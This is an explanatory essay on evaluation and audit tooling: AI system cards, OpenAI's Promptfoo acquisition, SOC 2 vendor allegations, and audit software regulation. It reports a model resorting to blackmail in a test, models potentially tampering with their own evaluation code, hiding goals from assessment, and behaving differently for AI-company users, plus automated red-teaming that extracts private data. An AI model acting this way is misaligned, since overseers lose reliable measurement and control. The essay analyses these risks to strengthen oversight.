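A sound model is almost certain to pass at some point, so a pass now favours soundness by only about 1.1 to 1. A reader who began undecided would be 83% confident in the model after a pass on a single test, but only 53% confident after learning that the developer had up to ten tries. These assumptions are too harsh on developers, because retraining often removes the flaw. Successive snapshots also resemble each other, so their test results aren't fully independent. But to judge how much a pass is worth, a reader needs to know how many tries there were and what changed between them.

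Two people who co-wrote the system card replied to nostalgebraist. One said the description didn't fit this release. Most of the assessment had used adaptive methods, in which people and automated tools search for inputs that make the model misbehave, so there was no fixed list for the model to learn. The team had also documented some bad behaviour without training specifically against it. For example, Opus 4 would resort to blackmail in one scenario, and the team didn't understand why. The only targeted fix available was to train on very similar scenarios, which the team considered too narrow. The co-author conceded, though, that the same problem could arise with adaptive testing, since a developer could keep training until its best testers found nothing.

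The other co-author said the team's actual rule was to continue until it was reasonably confident that no remaining problem was serious enough to delay the launch. The team hadn't set aside any tests to ignore until the end, but it put less weight on tests it had used heavily in training. This co-author also thought a deceptive model would very likely have slipped up earlier in training, when it was less capable.

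Both agreed that the assessment was not a safety case. According to the first, the argument for releasing Opus 4 was mainly that it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. That argument was good in 2025, but it gets weaker with each model. By Opus 4.6, Anthropic was warning that confidently ruling out its capability thresholds was "becoming increasingly difficult". As the argument weakens, more depends on the behavioural tests, which nostalgebraist's objection threatens most.

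Testing many snapshots of a model threatens behavioural evaluations most, because of how developers use the snapshots. For dangerous capabilities, Anthropic counted the highest score among Opus 4.6's snapshots, so testing more of them could raise the reported danger but not lower it. For behaviour, the released model's score is the one that matters, and testing more snapshots gives Anthropic more chances to find one that behaves well in the tests.

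nostalgebraist suggested using some tests much less often, ideally only once, after all the training is done. The difficulty is that a developer whose model fails the last test will presumably try to fix the model, and then the last test has become part of training as well. One of the co-authors floated a different idea: letting neutral experts skim the tens of thousands of pages of examples and small tests in the company's internal documents and chat threads. That would at least show them the failed attempts.

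### Models that help to test themselves

Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that evaluated it, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card and warned that a misaligned model could influence the infrastructure that measures its capabilities. It also warned that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. For example, a change that discarded failed runs could look like a routine repair.

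Anthropic thought the risk was not significant in this case because it believes its current training methods are unlikely to produce models with dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and because it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is circular if the search for those goals used software that the model had worked on. The first is not circular, but it is a general belief about training and provides no evidence about the code. Neither reason rules out ordinary mistakes, since a model with no bad intentions can put a bug in a scoring script and a hurried team can miss it. A more direct check would be to have people review the changes and to rerun a sample of the tests with the old code.

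METR (2026), an outside group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's later risk report on Opus 4.6. In that report, Anthropic claimed, among other things, that the model had no dangerous coherent goals and was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from its assessment. METR drew partly on its own measurements, including an estimate of how long a task the model can complete, so at least some of the evidence came from outside Anthropic's software. The AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, credited Anthropic for publishing so much detail but argued that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight".

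Mowshowitz described most of the Opus 4.6 card as "Claude evaluating Claude", and the same complaint came up with Opus 4.8 in May 2026. Anthropic announced that Opus 4.8 had substantially lower rates of misaligned behaviour than Opus 4.7, and rates similar to those of Claude Mythos Preview, its best-aligned model. The two comparison models had also done much of the assessment. Opus 4.7 summarised Opus 4.8's training transcripts so that Anthropic could screen them for worrying behaviour, and it scored how well Opus 4.8 followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Mythos Preview and a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7 took part in about 2,600 automated audit sessions. Mythos Preview then reviewed the draft of the alignment section.

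One critic of the card objected that models from the same family, with similar training, may share blind spots. If they do, they could agree on a wrong verdict. Anthropic acknowledged that the scores might inherit Opus 4.7's biases. It tested whether the judge scored work more favourably when the work was labelled as Claude's, and treated the result as evidence that self-preference was not a large factor. But that test detects only favouritism triggered by the label. If Opus 4.7 overlooks a subtle evasion because it would reason the same way, it will do so whether or not the work is labelled.

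The UK AI Security Institute and the company Andon Labs also tested Opus 4.8, which reduces the problem, although their version of the automated audit covered fewer scenarios. Adding a judge model from another developer would be an easy further check, but it wouldn't catch everything because companies train their models on much of the same public text.

### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

On 9 March 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, whose software many other companies use to test their AI products. Ian Webster started Promptfoo as a side project while leading a team at Discord, and he and Michael D'Angelo turned it into a business in 2024.

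A user of Promptfoo writes a configuration file that lists the prompts, the models to test and the rules for scoring their answers. The software runs the tests and can show the results for several models side by side. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* describes how it can also use specialised models to talk to a customer's application as a hostile user would, for instance to make it reveal private data. When an attack succeeds, the software records it, analyses why it worked, and refines the attack to look for deeper weaknesses.

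More than 350,000 developers had used Promptfoo by the time of the deal, and 130,000 used it each month, according to Webster and D'Angelo in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*. Its customers included teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500. Promptfoo's website also listed teams at Anthropic and Google as users, so OpenAI was buying a tool that its direct competitors used.

OpenAI (2026) said it would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies to build and run AI agents. Besides automated security tests, it promised "integrated reporting and traceability" to help customers document their testing, monitor changes over time, and meet "governance, risk, and compliance expectations". A customer could then build an agent on OpenAI's platform, test it with OpenAI's software, and show a regulator the resulting report. The customer would be responsible for the report,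 but OpenAI would have an interest in its contents, because a bad result could lead the customer to switch suppliers.

OpenAI also promised to keep developing the open-source version, and Webster and D'Angelo said it would continue to support a diverse range of providers and models. TechInformed, a business technology site, noted that the announcements did not give the price, a closing date, or a timetable for the reporting features, or explain how OpenAI would package those features commercially.

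The main promises seem to have held at first. By April 2026, Promptfoo's public code repository described it as "now part of OpenAI". The tool still had the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify the code, and it could still compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's and others.

On 3 June, OpenAI announced that it would close Evals, its own product for testing AI applications, and recommended Promptfoo as the replacement. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, existing tests would become read-only on 31 October, and the dashboard and programming interface would shut down on 30 November.

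The move to Promptfoo is in some ways an improvement for Evals customers. Evals kept their tests and results on OpenAI's platform. OpenAI owns Promptfoo too, but customers configure and operate it themselves, and they can run tests locally and keep the configuration file and raw log. However, OpenAI's *Moving from OpenAI Evals to Promptfoo* (2026) explains that each test has to be recreated by hand. It warns that scores based on text similarity may not match the old ones, and that customers should validate any judge model they rebuild. A company that wanted to show how its system had changed during 2026 might therefore see its scores jump because the tool changed, and it would struggle to identify the cause if it hadn't saved its old results before the shutdown. OpenAI doesn't seem to have gained anything from this, but its decision changed how all of these customers measure their systems.

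The open licence limits what OpenAI can do with Promptfoo. Anyone can read the published code, look for changes that favour OpenAI's models, and keep using an older copy if they find any. But the licence doesn't oblige OpenAI to release future versions on the same terms, or to publish the reporting features it builds into Frontier. Neglect would also be harder to spot than a biased change. If the library of attacks slowly fell behind on weaknesses that mainly affect OpenAI's models, reading the code would not reveal it. Anthropic, by contrast, handed Petri to Meridian Labs.

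Promptfoo's existing compliance features show how much an owner can decide through defaults. Its guide *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* matches groups of tests to numbered items in a voluntary framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Item 2.11 covers fairness and bias, and Promptfoo tests it with prompts that try to elicit harassment, hate speech and insults. A hiring system could pass all of these tests and still rank women below equally qualified men. Item 2.5 requires evidence that a system is valid and reliable, but the guide lists only a test for "excessive agency", meaning that the AI takes actions nobody authorised.

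Promptfoo warns that automated tests should be only part of a wider compliance programme, and it names three items, including environmental impact, that need other processes. Someone who reads the whole guide will understand this, but someone who receives a finished report with a good score next to "2.11 Fairness and bias" probably won't. There is no sign that these choices favour OpenAI, and they may well predate the purchase, but OpenAI now decides whether to improve them.

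### Who built earlier audit tools

Companies controlled much of the access to evidence about AI systems well before these cases. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) catalogued 390 tools for auditing AI, with data up to September 2023, and included interviews with 35 people who build or use such tools. For-profit organisations had built 75% of the "transparency infrastructure", which gives outsiders controlled access to an operator's models or data. They had built only 19% of the data-collection tools, which auditors use to gather evidence themselves, for example by scraping websites or asking users to donate their data. A quarter of the transparency tools were open source, compared with 74% of the data-collection tools.

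The 75% figure is limited evidence because it represents nine of only 12 transparency tools. The researchers define the category as interfaces and databases hosted by the operators of AI systems. Many of those operators are companies, so a high for-profit share is unsurprising. "For-profit" includes start-ups as well as large AI developers. The figure records who built a tool, not who configures it today, pays for it or holds its data. Many of the tools were for auditing online platforms and older kinds of AI, so the percentages may not be a good guide to the software used to produce a 2026 system card.

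The interviews are better evidence about control, although the researchers found their interviewees mainly through their own contacts. Auditors described having to disclose the purpose of a study before a company would let them use its interface, which could compromise the result. They also said that companies often left out key details, such as the model version or how they had sampled the data. One auditor from a civil society group complained that companies usually give access only to people "willing to say nice things" about the technology. Ojewale and colleagues add that internal audits, despite their better access, can give false assurance, or "audit washing". Many of the outside auditors responded by writing their own software, such as scrapers, which gave them control of the tool. But one of them, a journalist, said that scrapers "break all the time", and auditors who needed a company's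 internal data still had to ask the company for it.

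## When a compliance software vendor controls the tool

A company that uses AI to screen job applicants will probably buy its documentation tools from a compliance software vendor rather than build them. The vendor has no model of its own to defend, so it avoids the developer's most obvious conflict of interest. But it still needs customers, and they want documents that make them look good. The vendor may also influence which auditor they hire. Most of the evidence about this arrangement comes from SOC 2, a type of security report that software companies show to prospective customers.

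### How SOC 2 software works

In a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) examination, a certified public accountant (CPA) checks the controls that a company uses to protect customer data, such as encrypting laptops or removing a former employee's access. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, which can be as short as three months. SOC 2 is voluntary, but many large businesses ask for a report before they buy software.

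In the report, the company describes its systems and lists its controls, and its managers sign a statement that the description is accurate. The auditor decides how to test each control, runs the tests, and writes up the results and an overall opinion. Readers who trust the report are mainly trusting the auditor's part.

Dozens of vendors now sell software to speed this up, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*. The software can connect to the company's systems and copy evidence into a dashboard, and it often comes with template policies the company can adopt. Most vendors aren't accounting firms, so they can't issue the report. Some have built networks of audit firms to issue it for their clients. These firms are often small, and some have overseas operations.

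### Who pays, and what they want

A start-up usually wants a SOC 2 report because a large customer has asked for one, and every week of waiting may delay the sale. Vendors advertise to start-ups in this position. *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing deals* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the vendor Scytale used billboards and an LED truck during New York Tech Week in June 2026 to reach start-ups whose prospects had just asked for a report they didn't have. The customer may not read the report closely once it arrives. Chio, who runs the software company Coverbase, writes that at that point "everyone breathes a little easier and moves on". If so, the start-up gets most of the commercial benefit however careful the examination was.

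Vendors argue that they make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient, and a low price doesn't prove that an examination was poor. Some companies want the auditor to find problems so they can fix them. But a company that paid for a thorough examination can't easily show that its clean report is worth more than a competitor's.

The client may pay the vendor and the auditor separately, or buy a bundle in which the vendor sets the price of both. Either way, an auditor who gets clients through a vendor has a reason to keep the vendor happy. Suppose an auditor charges $2,000 per examination and one vendor sends it 300 clients a year. Losing one client over an unfavorable report costs the auditor $2,000, but losing the vendor's referrals costs it $600,000 a year. The vendor could get much the same effect as asking for a lenient report by setting a deadline that leaves no time for careful testing.

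The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) published guidance on auditors' relationships with these vendors in April 2026. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* summarises the contract terms that worry the AICPA. An auditor may lose its independence if a vendor effectively controls its fee. Other terms would let the vendor sit in on the auditor's discussions with the client, stop the auditor from telling the client about the tool's faults, or make the auditor pay the vendor for access to evidence. The payment term would give the vendor a lot of power, since an auditor who fell out with the vendor might be unable to see the client's records.

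Grant Thornton's *What businesses need to know about SOC 2 developments* describes an earlier AICPA alert that raised a related concern. The AICPA warned that when a vendor goes into business with an audit firm, and the firm's examination relies on information from the vendor's tool, the result can be a form of self-review. It also warned that some vendors' websites listed auditors who didn't appear to have a CPA licence.

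### The allegations against Delve

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar left MIT in 2023 to build Delve, which sold compliance software and promised that AI agents would do most of the paperwork. In July 2025 the company raised $32 million at a valuation of about $300 million, in a round led by the investment firm Insight Partners.

In late December 2025, an anonymous sender emailed hundreds of Delve's clients to say that a public Google spreadsheet linked to their confidential audit reports, and that Delve was writing the reports itself. Kaushik told clients that human error had exposed an internal document with links to draft reports, and that the claims about the audits were false. On 19 March 2026, a former client writing as DeepDelver (2026) published *Delve*, a long analysis of the leaked files. Its central allegation was that Delve's software wrote the auditors' conclusions before any auditor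 had looked at the evidence.

DeepDelver found the same sentence about security software on employees' devices in 493 of the 494 leaked SOC 2 reports. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two reports can share many sentences and still describe different examinations. Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* attributes the overlap to the standard sets of controls that most compliance platforms offer. Auditors had also complained about near-identical reports elsewhere in the market before DeepDelver's post.

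Standard controls can't explain identical test results so easily. The leak included 259 Type II reports, and DeepDelver found that all 259 listed the same four controls as impossible to test, each time because the relevant event had not occurred. One of the four was the deletion of a customer's data when the customer leaves, which the auditor supposedly couldn't test because no customer had left. Even if each company had a 98% chance of keeping every customer during the period, the probability that all 259 did so would be about half a percent:

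$$0.98^{259} \approx 0.005$$

Another of the four controls was having cybersecurity insurance, which an auditor can test by asking to see the policy. Yet all 259 reports stated that the control couldn't be tested because there had been no cyber incidents, which has nothing to do with whether the company was insured. An auditor who had thought about the control seems unlikely to have written this.

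Some of the drafts already contained the auditor's tests and conclusions, while the spaces for the client's description of its business were still blank. The spreadsheet also had rows that looked like software tests, with company names such as "g" and "sdf". There were reports for these rows too, and the one for "g", which was not a real company, included an independent auditor's report.

The most important question is whether the auditors later tested the controls and replaced the template's conclusions with their own. If they did, the drafts would be careless but not fraudulent. DeepDelver compared drafts with the final reports that some clients had published and found no change except the auditor's digital signature. The post shows this comparison for only a couple of companies, though DeepDelver says the same is true of the others. The auditors' working papers, which should record who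 tested what and when, would be much better evidence.

DeepDelver also alleges that over 99% of Delve's clients in the previous six months went through two firms, Accorp and Gradient, and that both operated from India with only nominal US offices. It isn't clear how DeepDelver arrived at the 99%. The leaked spreadsheet was titled "Ongoing Accorp audits", so it would mostly list Accorp's clients whatever other firms Delve used. Delve claimed more than 1,700 customers in total, and at least one well-known client, the software company Lovable, had a report from a different auditor. An auditor's location is also poor evidence of the quality of its work, and matters far less than whether it had the right licence and did the tests.

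The prices are more informative, if DeepDelver's account is accurate. Delve first asked for $15,000 for SOC 2, then offered it for $6,000 along with ISO 27001, another security certification, and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into the client's systems. When DeepDelver approached Gradient directly, a Gradient director offered both SOC 2 and ISO 27001 for under $2,000, though DeepDelver didn't publish the messages. That price would pay for only a few days of a qualified person's time, which doesn't seem enough to test dozens of controls properly and carry out a second assessment.

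### Templates and Delve's defence

The other main allegation concerns the clients' own evidence. According to DeepDelver, Delve's platform came with completed minutes of board meetings, a list of ten risks and three simulated security incidents, each of which the client could accept with a click. It also offered every new client a public "trust page" listing security measures before the client had done any work. Delve replied that these materials were templates, which other compliance platforms also offer, and that clients were responsible for reviewing and correcting them.

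Both accounts could be partly true. A template for board minutes is harmless if the client fills it in after a real meeting, but it becomes false evidence if the client accepts it without holding one, even though the vendor may never have told anyone to lie. DeepDelver admits that their own company knowingly adopted inaccurate policies because rewriting them would have taken a week. It then repeated the false claims in security questionnaires it sent to customers. The company made the final choice, but Delve had made inaccurate policies much quicker to produce than accurate ones.

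Delve also denied issuing any reports. It said that independent, licensed auditors tested the controls and issued the final opinions, that clients could choose their own auditor, and that its network consisted of established firms that other platforms also used. But in the process Delve described, the customer receives a draft report to edit, and the auditors test the controls "next". So Delve and its critic agree that a draft existed before the testing, and disagree about what it contained and whether the auditors did their job. Delve added that its templates came from auditors. That might answer the charge that a software company was acting as the auditor, but a conclusion written before the test isn't evidence, even if an auditor wrote it. In its response, Delve did not address the insurance finding or the reports with blank company descriptions.

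### What happened next

Delve clients including Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x announced that they were moving to rival platforms, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator, one of Delve's investors, removed the company from its directory, which Kocalar described as "parting ways". The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" built on fabricated claims and data taken out of context.

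On 3 April 2026, Delve said its investigation had found evidence of a breach by someone posing as a customer. If so, that may explain how the files leaked, but it doesn't explain how the auditors' conclusions came to be in them. The next day, according to a timeline published by Infinity Compliance, Kaushik apologised for operational gaps during the company's rapid growth. He promised a new network of auditors and free repeat audits for every customer, but did not admit fraud. Kocalar said Delve would carry on, and it was still operating in April 2026.

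The accounting profession has responded most actively. The AICPA announced that it was looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it did not name. It can discipline its own members and help refer unlicensed practitioners to state accountancy boards. But a software vendor is neither a member nor a licensed accountant, so these powers apply to the auditor who signed a report, not to the company whose tool produced it.

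The AICPA also changed its advice for peer review, in which accountants check the work of other firms. Reviewers had often looked at only one SOC 2 file per firm, so they couldn't tell whether the firm's other files were the same. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that reviewers may now select about five files and compare them if timelines look unreasonable or there are other warning signs. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the work will probably fail the review. In June 2026 the AICPA planned to start contacting the leaders of these reviews early on to help them choose files. This is a sensible remedy for copied reports, though the AICPA isn't neutral, since many of its members charge more than the vendors' partner firms and are losing business to them.

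Litigation has so far added little evidence. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed*, a blog post from another compliance vendor, blames a data breach at Mercor, which supplies data to AI companies, on Mercor's trust in a "fraudulent compliance startup". But the plaintiffs in the class action it describes, filed on 1 April 2026, accuse Mercor of failing to maintain basic security. A company with a sound audit can also be breached. Neither the AICPA's notice nor Y Combinator's departure proves DeepDelver's allegations.

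### Are automatic records better than screenshots?

Vendors argue convincingly that their software produces better evidence than clients collect by hand, and even some of their critics agree. Traditionally, a client proved that its controls worked by sending the auditor dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets. A screenshot shows one machine at one moment, and the client chooses both. Software that connects directly to the client's systems can check every machine every day.

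Suppose a company has 200 laptops, and four of them lack disk encryption. An auditor who checks a random sample of 25 will miss all four more than half the time:

$$\frac{\binom{196}{25}}{\binom{200}{25}} \approx 0.58$$

An automatic check of all 200 laptops would find the four that are unencrypted. But the software can only check laptops that someone has connected to it. If the four belong to contractors whom nobody added to the system, the dashboard will show that 196 out of 196 laptops are encrypted. The auditor would need a separate list, such as the company's purchase records, to notice that any were missing.

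The vendors are right that automatic collection can be better than screenshots, as long as the auditor can check that it covers everything. But their argument doesn't apply to evidence that a computer can't collect, such as whether a board discussed security or a manager thought seriously about a risk. It also doesn't apply to software that merely stores screenshots. DeepDelver says that most of Delve's "integrations" only stored screenshots, while Delve claims more than 120 automated "integrations and subservices". A client could test any particular integration by changing a setting and checking whether the dashboard shows the change.

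Better collection doesn't justify automating the auditor's conclusions either. *SOC Reports* (2026), by the audit firm AAFCPAs, describes these tools as good for coordinating an examination but warns that a perfect report can be a reason for concern, because most organisations have some exceptions. A vendor that promises every client a clean result is promising something honest testing usually won't deliver.

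A tool that copies every AI test run straight from the developer's test system will produce a better record than a developer who picks transcripts by hand, but it will miss any tests that engineers run elsewhere first.

### From security reports to AI documentation

Vendors including Credo AI, Vanta, OneTrust and IBM sell AI governance platforms, which help companies track their AI systems and record the risks and safeguards. This market partly overlaps with the one for SOC 2 software. Vanta sells both, and by 2025 Delve had expanded to cover the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, according to a company profile on YesPress. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, risk assessments and division of responsibilities. An outside body can certify that a company meets the standard, but certification doesn't show that any particular model is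 safe.

How much a platform can distort the evidence depends on which services the vendor sells. If the platform only stores documents, the client still writes them. If it drafts them, its templates influence what every client discloses and leaves out. A vendor that refers clients to auditors introduces the financial pressures of the SOC 2 market, and one that also sells assessments ends up reviewing its own work. Buyers should therefore ask what the software does and how the vendor makes money, including whether it receives anything for referrals.

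ISO/IEC 42001 is probably the closest match to the Delve case, because much of the evidence consists of policies and records of internal processes, which a template can imitate. The problems alleged at Delve required auditors who were willing to sign, but for most of the high-risk uses listed in the EU's AI Act, including hiring, the provider assesses its own system and no outside auditor has to approve the technical documentation. A hiring software company could include a vendor's default text, such as a statement that a trained recruiter reviews every rejection, without any outsider asking whether it is true.

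Test results are harder to copy from a template. Two models will rarely have the same error rate on the same test, so identical figures in hundreds of files would stand out. The vendor's default scoring rules and exclusions can still shift the figures, and such a shift would be much harder to find than a repeated sentence. The SOC 2 market offers little guidance on this problem because most of its controls have a clear yes-or-no answer, such as whether a laptop is encrypted.

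The largest AI developers also differ from Delve's typical client. There are few of them, they have their own testing teams, and each model attracts outside researchers who would notice copied text in a system card. An Illinois auditor is more likely to depend on one very large client than on a vendor that sends it hundreds of small ones. The SOC 2 problems are more likely to recur among the many smaller companies that build AI into hiring, lending or medical products and need paperwork quickly.

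Secrecy would make those problems harder to catch. Auditors restrict SOC 2 reports to specified readers, so a customer of one of Delve's clients would normally have seen one report and had nothing to compare it with. Outsiders could search hundreds of the reports at once only after a leak. The EU's technical files are also confidential, but an authority that requested files from many companies could run the same kind of search in an afternoon. If it found the same risk assessment in 50 files, it would know which companies to ask for the underlying records, though the match wouldn't prove that any of the files was false.

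## When the auditor controls the tool

An auditor can avoid relying on a developer's or vendor's software by using its own, as financial auditors already do. The client can then no longer decide how the auditor tests its records, but a flaw in the auditor's tool can affect every client at once, and few people outside the firm could find it. Auditors can also earn money by building the software that produces the records they later check. US law has banned auditors from doing this for public companies they audit since 2002, and AI evaluators now face similar temptations.

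### What audit software does

A large company may record millions of transactions a year in its ledger, so its auditor can't check every entry by hand to judge whether the financial statements are substantially right. Audit software imports the ledger, converts it into a standard format, and draws samples for the auditor to compare with invoices and contracts. It can also recalculate the company's figures, compare them with outside data, and check whether related transactions are consistent, as CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Adopts New Rules for Auditors on Technology-Aided Analysis* explains. For example, if sales rose by a third but payments from customers didn't, the auditor would want to know why. The software also stores the working papers, which record what the auditor tested and concluded.

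As with the laptops in a SOC 2 examination, software can check every entry in a ledger, while a person would have to take a sample. If ten entries are fraudulent, the software might flag all ten along with 400 honest ones that look odd, and somebody then has to investigate all 410. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of US public companies. Its chair at the time, Williams, warned in *Chair Williams Statement on Adoption of Amendments to Clarify Auditor Responsibilities* that auditors who don't properly investigate what their tools flag may miss misstatements.

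Large audit firms tend to develop their own tools, such as KPMG's Clara and EY's Canvas, while smaller firms are more likely to buy from vendors such as Caseware. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates audit in the UK, reviewed the six largest firms there: BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) found that most of their tools came from the firm's global network or its UK developers. When no suitable tool existed, most of the firms preferred to build one, partly to have more control over how it worked.

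Even the largest audit firms don't build all their own tools. Their audit teams write some data tests in commercial products such as Alteryx, and firms such as PwC and Deloitte sometimes work with technology companies like Nvidia on AI tools, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Watchdog Issues First Guidance on Generative AI in Audit* (2026). Relying on outside tools is a harder problem for AI evaluators, because the judge model in their software may come from a company they assess. That company's safeguards can also interfere with testing, as OpenAI's did in some of Slater and colleagues' tests.

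### What the auditor gains, and what it still needs from the client

An auditor's own tool is useful mainly because the client can't adjust the test after seeing the result. The hypothetical developer, for example, reported a 2.2% rate of harmful output after dropping its incomplete runs. An auditor with the raw log and its own scoring software could have recalculated the rate as 3% and seen that 100 runs hadn't finished.

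An outside tool also lets the auditor choose how to appear to the model. In August 2026, researchers at the nonprofit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who the user seemed to be. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI company. An auditor who tests a model through the developer's internal accounts may therefore see more careful behaviour than the public does.

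Even a tool the auditor controls can't analyse records that the client leaves out, just as a compliance dashboard can't check a laptop that isn't connected to it. The firms in the FRC's review said their audit teams were responsible for checking that the data going into a tool was complete and accurate, though some of their forms for approving tools didn't state this explicitly.

A company can also alter a record from an independent source before the auditor receives it. For example, a bank might send the company an electronic statement, which the company could edit before forwarding it as outside evidence. WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025) describes a new paragraph, .10A, in the PCAOB's evidence standard that requires auditors to evaluate whether such information is reliable.

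This was difficult even for a mature profession. In July 2025 the Center for Audit Quality, which represents US audit firms, told the PCAOB that some of its members were worried about whether they could comply and still had unanswered questions about the paragraph (CAQ, 2025). The PCAOB responded with a policy statement in September and worked examples in October. AI auditors will probably find the same task harder, because a financial auditor who doubts a bank statement can ask the bank, but the developer is often the only organisation that has the raw log.

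### Errors that reach every client

Suppose 1,000 companies have all committed the same kind of fraud, and each company's audit team has a 5% chance of overlooking it. If the teams work separately, about 50 will miss the fraud. Now suppose they all rely on one tool, and there is a 5% chance that the tool can't detect this kind of fraud. The expected number of misses is still 50, but there is now a 95% chance that every team catches the fraud and a 5% chance that they all miss it. If they all miss it, nobody learns that the tool is faulty.

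Firms try to prevent this by certifying a tool before they release it, which includes testing that it works as intended. Most of the six firms in the FRC's review certify tools under global rules. Their UK arms range from repeating the process to doing no extra testing of a globally certified tool, though those that do none typically contribute to the global tests. Relying on global certification avoids duplicate work and lets a firm correct a known fault everywhere at once, but a flaw that one central team misses can reach audits in many countries.

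A tool that uses AI can go wrong in more ways. FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) warns that a small error in one component can grow as other components process it, and that information can become distorted even when every component works as intended. In one of its examples, an auditor asks an AI tool to assess a company's controls one by one and then combine the results. Without instructions to look for weaknesses that several controls share, the tool may rate the whole set too highly. An AI safety auditor could make the same mistake by scoring ten safeguards separately when all ten depend on one classifier.

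Audit firms also find it hard to stop using a tool. Their templates, staff training and past working papers fit the tool they already have, and the FRC's guidance mentions the risk that people gradually lose the expertise to work without AI. Changing auditors can cause trouble for the client too, because the new firm's software may flag different entries. It could take a lot of work to establish whether the company's records had changed or only the test used to check them.

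Outsiders can't easily check any of this. The six firms keep their certification records centrally, so a reviewer who opens the file for a single audit won't normally find the evidence that the tool works. Separate FRC guidance calls for documentation in the audit file when a tool uses AI. That should help inspectors, but investors can't see audit files.

Audit firms have a reasonable case for some secrecy. If a firm published the exact amount at which its software flags a payment, a fraudster could keep every payment just below it. An AI developer could likewise train a model on published tests. But these are only reasons to keep the methods from the client or the public, and the firm could still show them to a regulator in confidence.

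### How regulators supervise the tools

The FRC's 2025 review covered automated tools in general, not only AI. It relied on the firms' answers from 2024, follow-up discussions, internal documents and a small sample of tools, so it is better evidence of how the firms managed their software than of whether the software worked.

Most of the firms had well-established certification processes, but none formally measured how its tools affected the quality of audits. They mainly monitored how many teams used the more popular tools, typically for licensing. A firm could therefore know that 900 teams had used a tool without knowing whether it had helped any of them find an error. The tools may well improve audits, but the firms had no systematic evidence that they do.

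Only two firms stated a tool's limitations in their certification forms, although others said they covered them in training or guidance. Some older tools had never gone through formal certification. Firms usually recertified a tool only after changing it, and generally relied on the person responsible for the tool to notice when it needed recertifying. One firm required recertification at least every three years, which seems wise because a tool can become unsuitable when clients' businesses change, even if its code stays the same. The firms acknowledged that their existing checks might not cover the risks of AI, and planned to update those checks.

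In the US, the PCAOB has amended two of its standards to cover how auditors analyse electronic data. It wants to reduce the risk that an auditor will run an impressive analysis and sign a report without enough evidence. Besides adding the rule on forwarded information, the amendments emphasise the importance of controls over information technology and of data detailed enough to be relevant, according to the Federal Register. Williams also hoped they would reassure auditors who had avoided these methods because they weren't sure the old standards allowed them. The amendments regulate how auditors gather and evaluate evidence, but don't set up a system for approving the software.

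The new rules apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. For companies that use the calendar year, the first audits under these rules will finish in early 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how well the rules work. The PCAOB's new standard on audit firms' quality control takes effect on 15 December 2026 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB shares questions and answers resource on QC 1000*).

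The FRC published its guidance on generative AI in March 2026, the first from any audit regulator. ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements* notes that the guidance wasn't a response to known failures and that the human auditor remains accountable for the work. The FRC developed the guidance in a working group that includes eight audit firms, according to its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet*. These firms probably know more about the tools than anyone else, but the FRC also regulates them.

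In October 2026 the AICPA, the US accountants' body that responded to the SOC 2 allegations, issued its own guide. In it, the AICPA advises auditors to find out early how far a client relies on AI in its financial reporting. According to *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026), the AICPA also covers the auditor's own tools and warns that AI can distort evidence and judgement unless firms strengthen their supervision. An auditor and client could soon both use AI on the same records. If their tools use the same underlying model, the auditor's tool may accept an error for the same reason the client's tool made it.

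### When the auditor builds the client's software

Section 201 of the U.S. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* bars an accounting firm from selling certain other services to a public company while auditing it, including "financial information systems design and implementation". The main worry is that an auditor that set up the software behind the accounts would later have to check its own work. The section doesn't stop auditors from testing a client's records with their own software, or from building systems for companies they don't audit.

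PwC's work for one client shows how a firm can break this rule even when it employs people to enforce it. In 2014 PwC was auditing a multinational technology company that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) calls Issuer A. The company wanted governance, risk and compliance software, which monitors controls over financial reporting, including limits on which employees can access critical financial functions. Auditors would later have to examine those controls.

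According to an SEC order (2019), the company's head of internal audit asked a PwC partner, Brandon Sprankle, whether PwC could propose to install the software and whether this would affect its independence. Sprankle answered that "we are absolutely permitted to implement so there will be no issues". The SEC found that he knew PwC's policies forbade it. He then negotiated and oversaw the project while serving on the audit team as an information technology specialist.

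PwC's draft contract described the work as assessments and recommendations. The client objected that the work was really an "implementation project that's been outsourced" to PwC, but the final contract kept similar wording. From August to mid-October 2014, PwC managed the project and did much of the design. The client's staff lacked the expertise to configure the system, and they let PwC make the decisions. One of them would type while a PwC employee told him what to do.

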